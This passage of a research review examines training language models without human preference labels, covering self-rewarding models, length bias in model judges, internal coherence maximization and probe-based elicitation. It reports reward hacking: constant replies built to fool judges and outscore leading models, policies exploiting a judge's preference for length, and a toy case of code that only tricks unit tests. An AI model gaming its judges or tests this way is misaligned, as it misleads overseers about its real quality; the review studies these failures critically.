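$M_1$ then created its own training data. A separate model wrote new prompts, and $M_1$ wrote four answers to each. $M_1$ also graded every answer from 0 to 5, adding a point each for qualities such as relevance and clarity. Yuan and colleagues averaged three gradings per answer to reduce noise. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the preferred response and the lowest-scoring answer became the rejected one, unless their scores were equal. Yuan and colleagues then trained $M_1$ on 3,964 of these pairs with direct preference optimization to make $M_2$. $M_2$ produced 6,942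 pairs in the same way, and they used these to train $M_3$.

The method uses some human labels. People had ranked the example answers highest, and Yuan and colleagues kept a grading example only if its scores agreed with human rankings. After that, the training signal came entirely from the model.

GPT-4 compared the models on 256 test prompts, judging each pair in both orders. The baseline in the table is Llama 2 70B trained only on the example answers.

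| Comparison | First model wins | Second model wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M_1$ against baseline | 30.5% | 30.9% | 38.6% |
| $M_2$ against $M_1$ | 55.5% | 11.7% | 32.8% |
| $M_3$ against $M_2$ | 47.7% | 12.5% | 39.8% |
| $M_3$ against baseline | 62.5% | 9.8% | 27.7% |

$M_2$'s win rate over $M_1$ is about 72% when ties count as half a win. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% for $M_1$ to 15.38% for $M_2$ and 20.44% for $M_3$, which put $M_3$ above Claude 2 and one version of GPT-4 on the leaderboard.

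On AlpacaEval's prompts, $M_2$'s responses were also 42% longer than $M_1$'s on average, and $M_3$'s were 64% longer than $M_2$'s. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the higher scores, and these win rates do not correct for it. Yin and colleagues later listed $M_3$ among their baselines but gave only its raw win rate.

Three researchers also compared each model's responses with the baseline's on 50 of the test prompts, without knowing which model had written which, and the majority vote decided each comparison. Later models had a larger advantage, as they did in GPT-4's verdicts, so it is unlikely that GPT-4 was rewarding something people could not see at all. But the raters were among the method's inventors, and people can favour longer answers too, so the check does not show how much of the improvement came from length.

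Yuan and colleagues also tested the models as judges. The baseline ordered pairs of responses the way people had 65.1% of the time, $M_1$ 78.7%, $M_2$ 80.4% and $M_3$ 81.7%. Most of this improvement came from the grading examples, which Yuan and colleagues had filtered using human rankings. The two rounds of self-training added only three points. The wording of the grading prompt mattered far more. With a different prompt, the baseline agreed with people 26.6% of the time. A report of a judge's verdicts should therefore include the exact prompt as well as the model's name.

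Comparisons of chat responses can also miss declines on other tasks. The model's score on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 57.5% for $M_1$ to 53.1% for $M_3$ while its win rates rose.

### Correcting for length

AlpacaEval's designers did not control for length at first, because people in the data they analysed favoured longer responses much as the judge did. Once developers began competing on the benchmark, they could exploit the judge's bias in ways that would probably not have worked on people. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the problem by changing only the instructions to GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary responses when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

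Their correction, like Lee and colleagues' for human raters, fits a curve to the verdicts and estimates the win rate at equal length. In simplified notation, the curve is

$$P(\text{judge prefers the policy}) = \sigma\left(q + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + d_x\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $q$ is the overall difference in quality between the policy and its opponent, and $d_x$ adjusts for how much prompt $x$ favours one of them. The middle term is the effect of length, where $\Delta$ is how much longer the policy's response is, $s$ is the typical spread of these length differences, and $\phi$ is how strongly length affects the verdict. Because $\tanh$ levels off, each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before.

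After estimating these quantities, Dubois and colleagues set $\Delta$ to zero and average the remaining probability over all the prompts:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x=1}^{N} \sigma(q + d_x)$$

The length correction also holds $\phi$ down slightly. Otherwise, a developer could shorten a model's responses to prompts it handles badly, and the correction would attribute the losses to length.

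With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% between the concise and detailed instructions. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models and the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Such high correlations are easier to reach when the models differ widely in quality, so they are weaker evidence that a judge can tell two similar policies apart.

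The correction can fail when a model's responses are nearly all long or nearly all short. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the curve then has too few examples to estimate the effect of length. Training often causes this, because a policy that has learned to write long responses tends to do so on every prompt.

Yin and colleagues' results show how much correcting for length can change a conclusion. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, self-training raised their model's win rate from 45.2% to 73.1%, but its length-controlled win rate rose only 4.1 points, from 64.2% to 68.3%. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the length-controlled win rate rose 18.1 points, from 51.1% to 69.2%.

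### High scores without answers

A more serious failure came from programs that gave the same reply to every prompt. Zheng and colleagues designed these replies to confuse the judge. The replies contained no useful information, yet the best of them scored higher than the leading verified models on all three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Constant reply | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
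| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Zheng and colleagues designed the replies without access to the benchmarks' prompts. Length control didn't help, since the replies were short. On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate was higher than the raw rate of 76.9%.

This was a deliberate attack on a known judge, and ordinary training is unlikely to find the same trick. Constant replies containing only self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons. Still, the result means that a high win rate alone can't show that a policy answers questions well. Anyone reading a few of these responses would have noticed the problem at once, but a policy that had learned a subtler way to exploit the judge could be much harder to spot.

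### Who checked the published methods

The table shows how researchers evaluated the trained policy for several methods that replace some or all human preference labels.

| Study | Training signal | Who judged the policy | Main comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | AI choices under written principles, for harmlessness | Crowdworkers | Policies trained on human labels |
| Kundu and colleagues | AI choices under one general principle | Crowdworkers | A policy trained with Bai and colleagues' method |
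| Lee and colleagues | AI labels or scores | Human raters | Supervised baseline; policy trained on human labels |
| Yuan and colleagues | The model's grades for its own answers | GPT-4; three authors on 50 prompts | Supervised baseline; earlier versions of the model |
| Liu and colleagues, contrasting prompts | Probabilities under opposing instructions | GPT-4; a preference model | Other label-free methods; policies trained on human labels |
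| Liu and colleagues, self-contrast | Example answers preferred to the model's own | Model judges on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval | Supervised baseline; policies trained on existing preference data |
| Bao and colleagues | AI choices under one general principle | GPT-4 | Policies trained on other AI feedback |
| Yin and colleagues | The model's ranking of its own answers | GPT-4, Qwen and Llama judges | Starting model; models trained on outside feedback |
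| Weng and colleagues | Scores from AI-written rubrics | Panel of model judges; three people from the same organisation | Starting model |

The three studies from 2022 and 2023 used human raters to compare policies. The six later ones relied mainly on model judges, and where people did compare the trained policy with another, the raters were authors or colleagues. Some of these studies instead used human judgments to validate the model judge. In the contrasting-prompts study, people labelled 1,000 pairs of generated responses, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 87.4%. Bao and colleagues found that people and GPT-4 gave similar accuracy figures for the study's preference models, and used this to justify evaluating the policies with GPT-4. That evidence covers responses generated before reinforcement learning, so it may not apply to the trained policy's responses.

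The contrasting-prompts study also made the most informative comparison of the six later studies. GPT-4 preferred the study's policy in 40% of cases and a policy trained by reinforcement learning on human labels in 38%, with 22% ties. It also preferred the study's policy, by 45% to 34%, to one trained on the same human data by direct preference optimization. Yin and colleagues' comparison models included some trained with UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback, so matching those models is weak evidence about what a developer loses by giving up human labels.

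### Human preferences inside the judge

Most of these outside judges had learned from human feedback. OpenAI used human preferences to train GPT-4, the most common judge in the table. The preference model in the contrasting-prompts study came from a project on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human labels therefore influenced the evaluation even when the policy was trained without them.

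A judge trained on human preferences is more useful as a check because it brings in information about those preferences that the training signal may lack. More of that information can also make the judge more accurate. In *LLMAdBench*, a judge built on a small model, Qwen3-8B, and trained on human preferences did better than the vote of eight judges without that training. Researchers also use human data to decide which judges to trust. For example, Dubois and colleagues measured their correction against human votes from Chatbot Arena.

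But GPT-4's own training on human preference labels also limits what a good result can prove. If GPT-4 prefers a label-free policy, that is evidence that the policy's developers could train it without collecting new preference labels, but not that they could do without human preference data altogether, since their test depended on labels that someone else had collected. A judge with no such training would avoid this dependence, but developers would still have to compare its verdicts with people's before trusting them.

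## The case for the model's own coherence

Developers trust an outside judge only after it has agreed with people, so human labels remain the final standard. Supporters of coherence methods doubt that the labels deserve this role, because each one is a noisy record of one person's view. A pretrained model has learned from vast amounts of text in which people answer, thank and correct one another, so it may already have a usable concept of a helpful answer.

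Near-ties are one source of noise in the human labels in *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback. Its annotators were the 16 candidates who agreed most often with five of the project's student authors. They called the preferred response only slightly better in around 18% of their judgments, and training treated these as ordinary preferences.

A model that learns from many labels can average out some of their noise. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters learned from 30% of the human labels in a dataset and then labelled the remaining pairs. Larger models trained on its labels scored 56.6% on average against their supervised baseline, compared with 53.9% for models trained on human labels. However, a preference model did the scoring, and the small model was trained on human labels.

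The argument matters most for tasks that people judge badly. Wen, Ankner and colleagues warn in *Unsupervised Elicitation* that human feedback on such tasks could train models to tell people what they want to hear. Held-out human comparisons might not catch this, because raters could prefer the same wrong answers.

### How internal coherence maximization works

Wen and colleagues developed ICM to label data using only a pretrained model, which marks statements as true or false. For preferences, one statement is that response A is better than response B, and a second is the opposite.

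ICM scores a whole set of labels at once. The first part of the score, mutual predictability, measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others:

$$P(D) = \sum_{i} \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $D$ is the labelled set, $x_i$ is a statement, $y_i$ is its label, and $P_\theta$ is the probability the model gives that label after reading every other labelled example. The second part, $I(D)$, counts logical contradictions, such as marking both "A is better" and "B is better" as true. The full score is

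$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of predictability and usually starts at 50.

Suppose the model has to label four statements about how an AI assistant should behave:

1. It should lie when the truth is unwelcome.
2. It should be honest when the truth is unwelcome.
3. It should write code that only tricks the unit tests (small automatic checks) into passing.
4. It should write code that really solves the problem.

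Labelling the four claims false, true, false, true creates no contradiction, and the labels fit a single idea of good conduct. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three, $P(D)$ is about −0.4. Labelling them false, true, true, false also creates no contradiction, but approval of cheating is harder to predict alongside approval of honesty. If the probability of each label drops to 0.4, $P(D)$ falls to about −3.7. Labelling all four true would make the labels easy to predict but create two contradictions.

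The reverse of the first labelling (true, false, true, false) is just as free of contradictions. ICM can reject it only because the model already associates the word "true" with some statements more than others. The method therefore relies on both consistency and what the model learned in pretraining.

The number of possible labellings doubles with every statement, so ICM searches for a good one instead of trying them all:

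1. It gives random labels to a few examples.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the existing labels.
3. It repairs contradictions and recalculates the score.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ drops from 10 towards 0.01 as the search goes on.

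Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start. In a test on questions about common misconceptions, starting with every label wrong lowered accuracy moderately. The contradiction count matters more for preference data, where the search without it almost always ended with the same label on every example.

### Results on benchmarks

Wen and colleagues trained Llama models on the finished labels and compared these models with models trained on other labels. The four tasks are to judge whether a solution to a school maths problem is correct (GSM8K), whether an answer to a question that invites a misconception is true (TruthfulQA), which of two responses is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca), and which of two blog posts a man wrote.

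| Task | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% (true labels) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% (true labels) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Blog posts | 80.5% (true labels) | 77.0% | 79.7% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% (single human labels) | 65.2% | 68.0% |

The blog posts are the clearest case where human labels were the weaker standard. Five annotators guessed each author's gender, and training on their guesses gave significantly worse results than ICM. The correct answers were on record, so nobody had to decide whether the annotators or the model understood the task better.

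Preferences have no such record. The test labels for Alpaca were the majority choice of four people, while the human-label model had learned from one person's choice per pair. Testing against a majority raises a model's measured agreement with people, and *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) adds that a majority vote can override a reasonable minority view. Both Alpaca models were tested on the same labels, so the use of majority labels alone can't explain the difference between their scores. But ICM may have scored higher because it avoided the noise in individual people's labels, without applying a better standard than people do for what makes a good response. The margin was also small, about 23 of the 933 test examples.

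In another experiment, Wen and colleagues corrupted true labels at random until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models given ICM's labels still did better than those given the corrupted labels. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding that random errors do less damage than one-sided ones, because the experiments measured different things. ICM's errors probably follow the model's own concepts, which makes its labels easier to learn. But a policy could exploit such consistent errors during reinforcement learning, and accuracy on a fixed test set would not reveal this.

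Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found a more basic problem with the TruthfulQA result. ICM's consistency rule for this dataset used the true labels: two answers to the same question had to get the same label if their true labels matched, and opposite labels if they didn't. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all have the same true label. Once a model correctly labels London as wrong, the rule gives it the correct labels for the other three without the model judging them. The 90.9% result therefore depends partly on true labels, which ICM was supposed to do without.

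Coherence explains less of the Alpaca result than it first appears to. When Shrivastava and colleagues showed the model a single example with a random label, its accuracy was within one percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples. The example may have done little more than clarify the task. They also found that a stray space at the end of the original prompts probably lowered the untrained model's scores, which would exaggerate the improvement from ICM.

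Researchers disagree about which part of ICM is responsible for its results. Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability the most important. Shrivastava and colleagues came close to the accuracy achieved with true labels by enforcing consistency and repeatedly feeding the model's predictions back to it as examples, without optimising mutual predictability directly. A researcher who mentored follow-up work added a note to the discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, saying they now doubted that mutual predictability is essential. The two positions are closer than they seem, because basing predictions on earlier ones often makes them easier to predict from one another.

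The success of these methods may also depend on small training sets. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the number of examples from about 2,000 to about 30,000, models trained on true labels gained roughly ten percentage points. The simple label-free methods they tested mostly gained nothing, and some collapsed to near chance. They did not test ICM at this size. The researchers attribute the difference to large training runs teaching a model new things that it can't get from its existing knowledge.

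### Assistants trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train general assistants. The first version of the experiment used nearly 400,000 response pairs from the data used to train Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. ICM labelled 6,000 pairs, and a reward model trained on those 6,000 labelled the rest. A final reward model trained on the full set scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, while one trained on the human labels scored 72.2%.

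They then trained one policy against each reward model for 20,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, and compared the policies using the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The label-free policy scored higher in 60% of comparisons, a lead of about 70 Elo points. The released Claude 3.5 Haiku scored higher than the human-label policy in 92% of comparisons, so both experimental policies were far weaker than the released model.

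A later version used Claude 4 Sonnet and a form of ICM that handles longer examples. This form splits the data into groups, trains a copy of the model on the labels of all but one group, and has that copy relabel the remaining group. On average, a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus gave the assistant trained without human labels about the same score as the one trained with them. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

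Wen and colleagues report no human comparison of the assistants' outputs in either version. This is a pity, because the two policies differed mainly in where their labels came from, so blinded raters could have shown directly what was lost by giving up human labels. The evidence comes instead from reward models that were built by the same company and had probably been trained on human preferences themselves.

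The reward model results also complicate the prediction that coherence will overtake human labels as models improve. With 5,000 training examples, ICM slightly outperformed human labels on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but human labels did better on the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. On two difficult parts of RewardBench, most of the reward models did little better than chance, while the Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on human labels reached 66%. Wen and colleagues still expect label-free methods to outperform human labels once models are broadly superhuman at the relevant tasks. They also write that ICM still needs human input, such as a description of the task or a set of written principles.

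### Coherence as regularization

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers $\pi$ as the logarithm of its joint probability under the model:

$$\chi(\pi) = \sum_{n} \log_2 P(a_n \mid a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

Each answer $a_n$ is conditioned on the answers before it, whereas ICM conditions each label on all the others. The quantity $-\chi(\pi)$ is roughly the number of bits needed to encode the answers with the model, so coherent answers are those the model compresses well.

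The most coherent set of answers need not contain the most likely individual answers. In an example about sauces, 30% of people use mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 17.5% use mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Taken separately, mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are each more popular than mayonnaise, at 35% against 30%, because some people combine them with other sauces. But mayonnaise on both is the more probable pair and has the higher coherence, at −1.74 against −2.51.

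In machine learning, regularization means penalising complicated solutions so that a model doesn't merely memorise its training examples. Qiu and colleagues show that coherence can supply the penalty. Given $N$ labelled examples, the method chooses the answers that maximise

$$\text{accuracy on the labelled examples} - \sqrt{\frac{L + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(e/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $L$ is the number of bits the answers take to describe under a chosen model, called the prior, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. For answers that take 50 bits to describe and a $\delta$ of 5%, the penalty is 0.73 with 100 labels and 0.07 with 10,000. Coherence therefore matters most when labels are scarce.

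Qiu and colleagues' main theorem gives a level of accuracy that the method will reach with high probability. This level is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates correct answers, and they argue that a pretrained model is the closest approximation available.

For human preferences, that is a large assumption. The text people write may be a good guide to facts, but it need not make the response they would choose the most probable one. The theorem also assumes some labelled examples and a very small $\delta$. Qiu and colleagues separately conjecture that coherence works without new labels, and they give an informal argument for this but no proof. They say the missing supervision comes from the pretraining data. They also note that a method with the best worst-case guarantee can still do worse than others on typical tasks, and they did not compare coherence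 with other kinds of regularization.

One experiment used coherence to check finished answers. GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions and deliberately wrong but convincing ones to groups of about five related maths problems. A much weaker model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them one at a time. The honest solutions scored higher when the score measured how much the solutions in a group helped to predict one another. This suggests that coherence can catch errors that a weak judge misses. But the one-at-a-time score was only the probability of the text, and asking the model for a verdict might have worked better. GPT-5 was also asked to deceive, and a policy trained to fool this check could be harder to catch.

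Qiu and colleagues also tested which kind of model makes the best prior by measuring how closely coherence tracked the ratings of eight models on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). As the priors grew larger, the match improved more with pretrained models as priors than with chat models trained on human feedback. Eight models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the ratings themselves summarize human preferences.

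### Comparing reward signals inside one model

Coherence can also mean that different ways of extracting a preference from the same model give the same answer. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared two. One is the verdict the model gives when prompted to act as a judge. The other comes from direct preference optimization, which gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ an implicit reward. Apart from a term that is the same for every response to the prompt, this reward is

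$$\beta\left[\log p_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{reference}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

where the two probabilities are those that the trained policy and a reference model give the response, and $\beta$ is a constant. The reward is high when the trained policy makes the response much more probable than the reference model does.

Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with the self-rewarding method and found that the two signals disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs in every round, about the rate expected by chance. When two signals pick different responses, at least one must differ from the human choice. At 50% disagreement, their average agreement with human labels therefore can't exceed 75%. Calculating this limit requires no human labels, so the check is a useful warning that the training data may be poor.

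A coherence check can't identify which signal is wrong, however. Zhou and colleagues note that on pairs from the previous round, the implicit reward mostly reproduces the earlier judge's labels, so disagreement with the current judge could mean that the judge has improved. They needed RewardBench's reference labels to find that the prompted judge was right only about 50% of the time on Mistral-7B, less often than the implicit reward.

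Agreement between the signals is more informative when their errors are independent. Two signals with independent errors that are right 60% and 70% of the time agree on 54% of pairs and are right on 78% of those. If both favour long answers, they will often agree on the same mistake. On RewardBench, accuracy was higher on the pairs where the two signals agreed than for either signal alone, so their errors did not overlap completely.

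Zhou and colleagues then trained the signals to agree and used only pairs on which they agreed for preference training. After three rounds, Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 10.8% to 24.9%, while ordinary self-rewarding training left it almost unchanged at 10.7%. But signals trained to agree will agree more often whether or not they are right, so their agreement becomes weaker evidence of quality.

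### Separating noise from real preferences

Coherence could help developers find mistakes in human labels. If reversing one label makes the rest of the set much easier to predict, the annotator may have misread the responses or clicked the wrong button. But the label may instead record a preference that the model doesn't expect. ICM cannot recover an arbitrary liking for poems about the sun, for example. The same difficulty could affect its use on moral questions, which *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) begins to study. The most direct way to tell an error from an unexpected preference is to ask people to judge the pair again.

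People are also needed to detect when a run goes wrong. Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reproduce ICM's Alpaca result with the official code and settings that its developers had confirmed. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the method had finished labelling 256 examples. Stopping early would have preserved the good labels, but the researchers could tell when to stop only by checking accuracy against human labels.

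Supporters can reply that people need to validate a coherence method only once, on tasks they judge well, before developers apply it to harder ones. This reply assumes that the harder tasks don't introduce new kinds of failure. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, warn that standard benchmarks are likely to make label-free methods look better than they are. They also warn that where people can't check the answers, a failure may go unnoticed until it causes serious harm.

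## Whether the model's idea of "better" is the one people mean

A model's labels can be coherent and still follow the wrong concept. Suppose a developer wants the model to pick the more helpful of two answers, but it picks the one that sounds more confident. Its labels would be consistent with each other, and on most pairs the confident answer may also be the more helpful one. The developer therefore couldn't detect the mistake from the coherence score or from a high rate of agreement with people on ordinary pairs.

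Coherence methods depend on the intended concept being salient, meaning that a pretrained model readily picks it out without labelled examples. To test this, developers need cases where the intended concept and a plausible rival give different answers.

### A preference the model could not guess

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues tested ICM on a preference they expected it to miss, an imagined person's love of poems about the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems and kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun. That poem was always the preferred one, but the task description said only to judge which poem was better. ICM, using a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, did no better than random guessing.

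No internal check could have revealed this failure, because ICM's score depends only on the poems, the task description and the model, and none of these contains information about this person's taste. For a second person who dislikes the sun and always prefers the poem the first person rejects, ICM would produce the same labels with the same score. Every label that is right for one person is wrong for the other, so ICM's accuracy for the two must average 50%. A longer search or stricter consistency rules wouldn't change that. Asking either person to judge a few dozen pairs would expose the problem.

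This case is extreme and easy to fix, since the developer could mention the sun in the task description. It would be more worrying if the description named the right concept but the labels still followed a different one.

### Why consistency fits many concepts

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, raised this objection against an earlier method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe sees each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and gives the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true. Training minimises

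$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero when either probability is zero. The hope behind CCS was that few features of a model other than its knowledge would satisfy both conditions.

A probe can get a perfect score by tracking any yes/no property of the questions. For example, let $h$ be 1 if a question has an even number of words and 0 otherwise, and set $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. The probabilities add up to one and one of them is always zero, so a probe that only tracks word count gets a perfect score. This proves that such solutions exist, but not that training will find them.

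Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested CCS and two other label-free methods on telling positive film reviews from negative ones, using the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When they added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. The two other methods mostly sorted the prompts by the added word, and many of the CCS probes did so perfectly. In a more realistic version, each prompt said whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive, with her opinion chosen at random. All three methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

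In a subtler test, Alice answered questions about a text's topic correctly unless the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes reproduced her wrong answers on companies, while the other two methods stayed accurate. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that in the film-review test, the probes may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched, not what Alice believed. Either way, the probes had not found the review's sentiment.

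Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to face the same difficulty. Representing what different people, political groups and cultures believe helps a model predict text. Each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so adding consistency rules may not single out the truth.

Wen and colleagues reply that ICM's mutual predictability addresses this problem. It probably rules out arbitrary properties such as word count, which a model would struggle to infer from a few labelled examples. But if every prompt states Alice's opinion, labels that match it are very easy to predict from one another. Mutual predictability favours the most salient concept, which helps only if people meant that concept.

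### Simple methods and easy benchmarks

The benchmarks on which ICM did well may not have contained a strong rival to the concept people had in mind. Shrivastava and colleagues scored well on them with a simpler method, bootstrapped labelling. The model first labels some examples without help. Eight of these labelled examples go into a prompt, which the model uses to label a new batch. The newly labelled examples then go into a longer prompt for the final round. The researchers also enforced logical consistency on the labels after each round.

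Results were measured as the share of the gap closed between an untrained model and one given true labels. If the untrained model scores 60% and true labels raise that to 80%, a method that reaches 79% closes 95% of the gap.

| Source of labels | Gap recovered by prompting | Gap recovered by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped labelling with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |

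Bootstrapping is also much cheaper. Labelling 1,000 examples took about 40 minutes, while ICM needed hours for 256 examples with the same model.

When the labels were random, the model must have found the right concept mainly from the task description and the look of the examples, as with the single randomly labelled example on Alpaca. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method would find a less obvious concept. Shrivastava and colleagues call their test conditions idealized because true and false examples were roughly balanced, no common feature was more salient than the right answer, and every example had an objective answer. They conclude that closing most of the gap on these datasets "is not a very high bar".

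### When a rival is more salient than the truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, removed each of those ideal conditions in turn. They tested bootstrapped labelling, CCS and several other methods on Llama models with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. They did not test ICM or any method that fine-tunes the model, so their results apply to ICM only to the extent that ICM behaves like bootstrapping.

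They first added a distracting feature to school maths problems. Each problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the feature favoured one of them at random.

| Added feature | How it appeared | Typical change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The prompt reported that a professor had given the same answer as one of the solutions | A drop of more than 10 percentage points |
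| Punctuation | One solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Within 5 points |
| Tense | One solution was in the past or future tense | Within 2 points |

The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion did the most damage because it was the most salient of the three features. This matters for preference data, where users often state an opinion and one response may simply agree with it.

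The next test used statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website. Each statement had one label for whether it was true and another for whether it leaned left or right, and the two were uncorrelated. Every method's labels mostly matched political leaning when the prompt specified it, but nearly every method's labels still matched political leaning better than factual correctness when the prompt specified factual correctness. Similarly, when the prompt specified sexual explicitness for comments from news sites, most methods' labels matched toxicity about as well or better. So naming the right concept in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the labels will match it, at least in models of this size.

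Unbalanced data had a less predictable effect. CCS and a similar method did significantly worse at judging maths solutions when every training example was correct, but about as well as usual or better when every example was incorrect. Preference pairs largely avoid this problem because each pair yields one true statement and one false one. Imbalance could matter more when a model labels single responses as harmful or harmless and nearly all of them are harmless. In a comparable task, the methods ranked safe sequences of computer commands against malicious ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no method scored above 0.75 except a probe trained on labelled examples of an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers. That probe scored 0.87 on the larger model but 0.67 on the smaller one.

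The last challenge concerned questions without an objective answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims about how things ought to be. A good method would be confident about the maths and give the political claims scores near the middle. They measured how much of the spread in scores came from the maths, where 50% means equal confidence in both and values near 100% are best. Every method they tested fell below 60%. According to their summary, bootstrapped labelling marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. Those labels are coherent, but a developer who used them to train an assistant would adopt one side's politics without deciding to.

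The researchers combined up to 256 probes, weighting each by its agreement with the others or by its performance on the easy number task. Some of these ensembles avoided tracking political leaning on the PolitiFact statements, but none reliably solved the problem across datasets.

### Moral judgments and the views of groups

Two studies from 2026 are more encouraging. They found that ICM could recover moral judgments and the opinions of particular groups. Alizadeh and colleagues tested it with four pretrained models on three benchmarks. One of these, Norm Bank, collects crowdworkers' judgments of everyday conduct, such as whether it's polite to quit a job without notice. ICM's labels matched these judgments at least 81% of the time with every model. Without ICM, the largest model matched them about 75% of the time, and the weakest was barely above chance. Training on ICM's labels worked about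 as well as training on human ones.

Results varied more on ETHICS, a benchmark that covers several moral theories. ICM raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 67% to 96% on common-sense morality, but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian questions, which compare how pleasant two outcomes are. The third benchmark checks whether a model affirms the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for 213 different groups. Pretrained models failed on 12.0% of statements and chat models on 9.9%, compared with 4.1% for ICM. This benchmark suits ICM because the intended answer, "everyone has this right", is also a very regular pattern.

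English-speaking annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain supplied most of the correct answers for ETHICS, and its designers discarded cases on which annotators disagreed. The remaining judgments are widely shared and probably common in the models' training text. Success on them shows that conventional morality is salient, but is little evidence about how models handle contested questions. Alizadeh and colleagues also trained one policy with ICM's labels and another with human labels. The first won 71.7% of comparisons between the two, but this result is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify who or what judged the comparisons.

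In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM to label examples of what a particular group believes or prefers. They then put these examples in a prompt and tested whether a chat model could predict the group's other answers. The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Benchmark | Whose judgment counted as correct | No examples | ICM labels | True labels |
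|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | Most common survey answer in each of 13 countries | 64% | 72% | 71% |
| OpinionQA | Majority survey answer among US Democrats, Republicans or Independents | 70% | 82% | 81% |
| Persona-Tailoring | Recorded preferences for four styles of response | 66–85%, depending on style | 79% | 79% |
| OvertonBench | A model judge's score out of 5 for how well an answer represents a political group | 3.79 | 4.29 | 4.44 |

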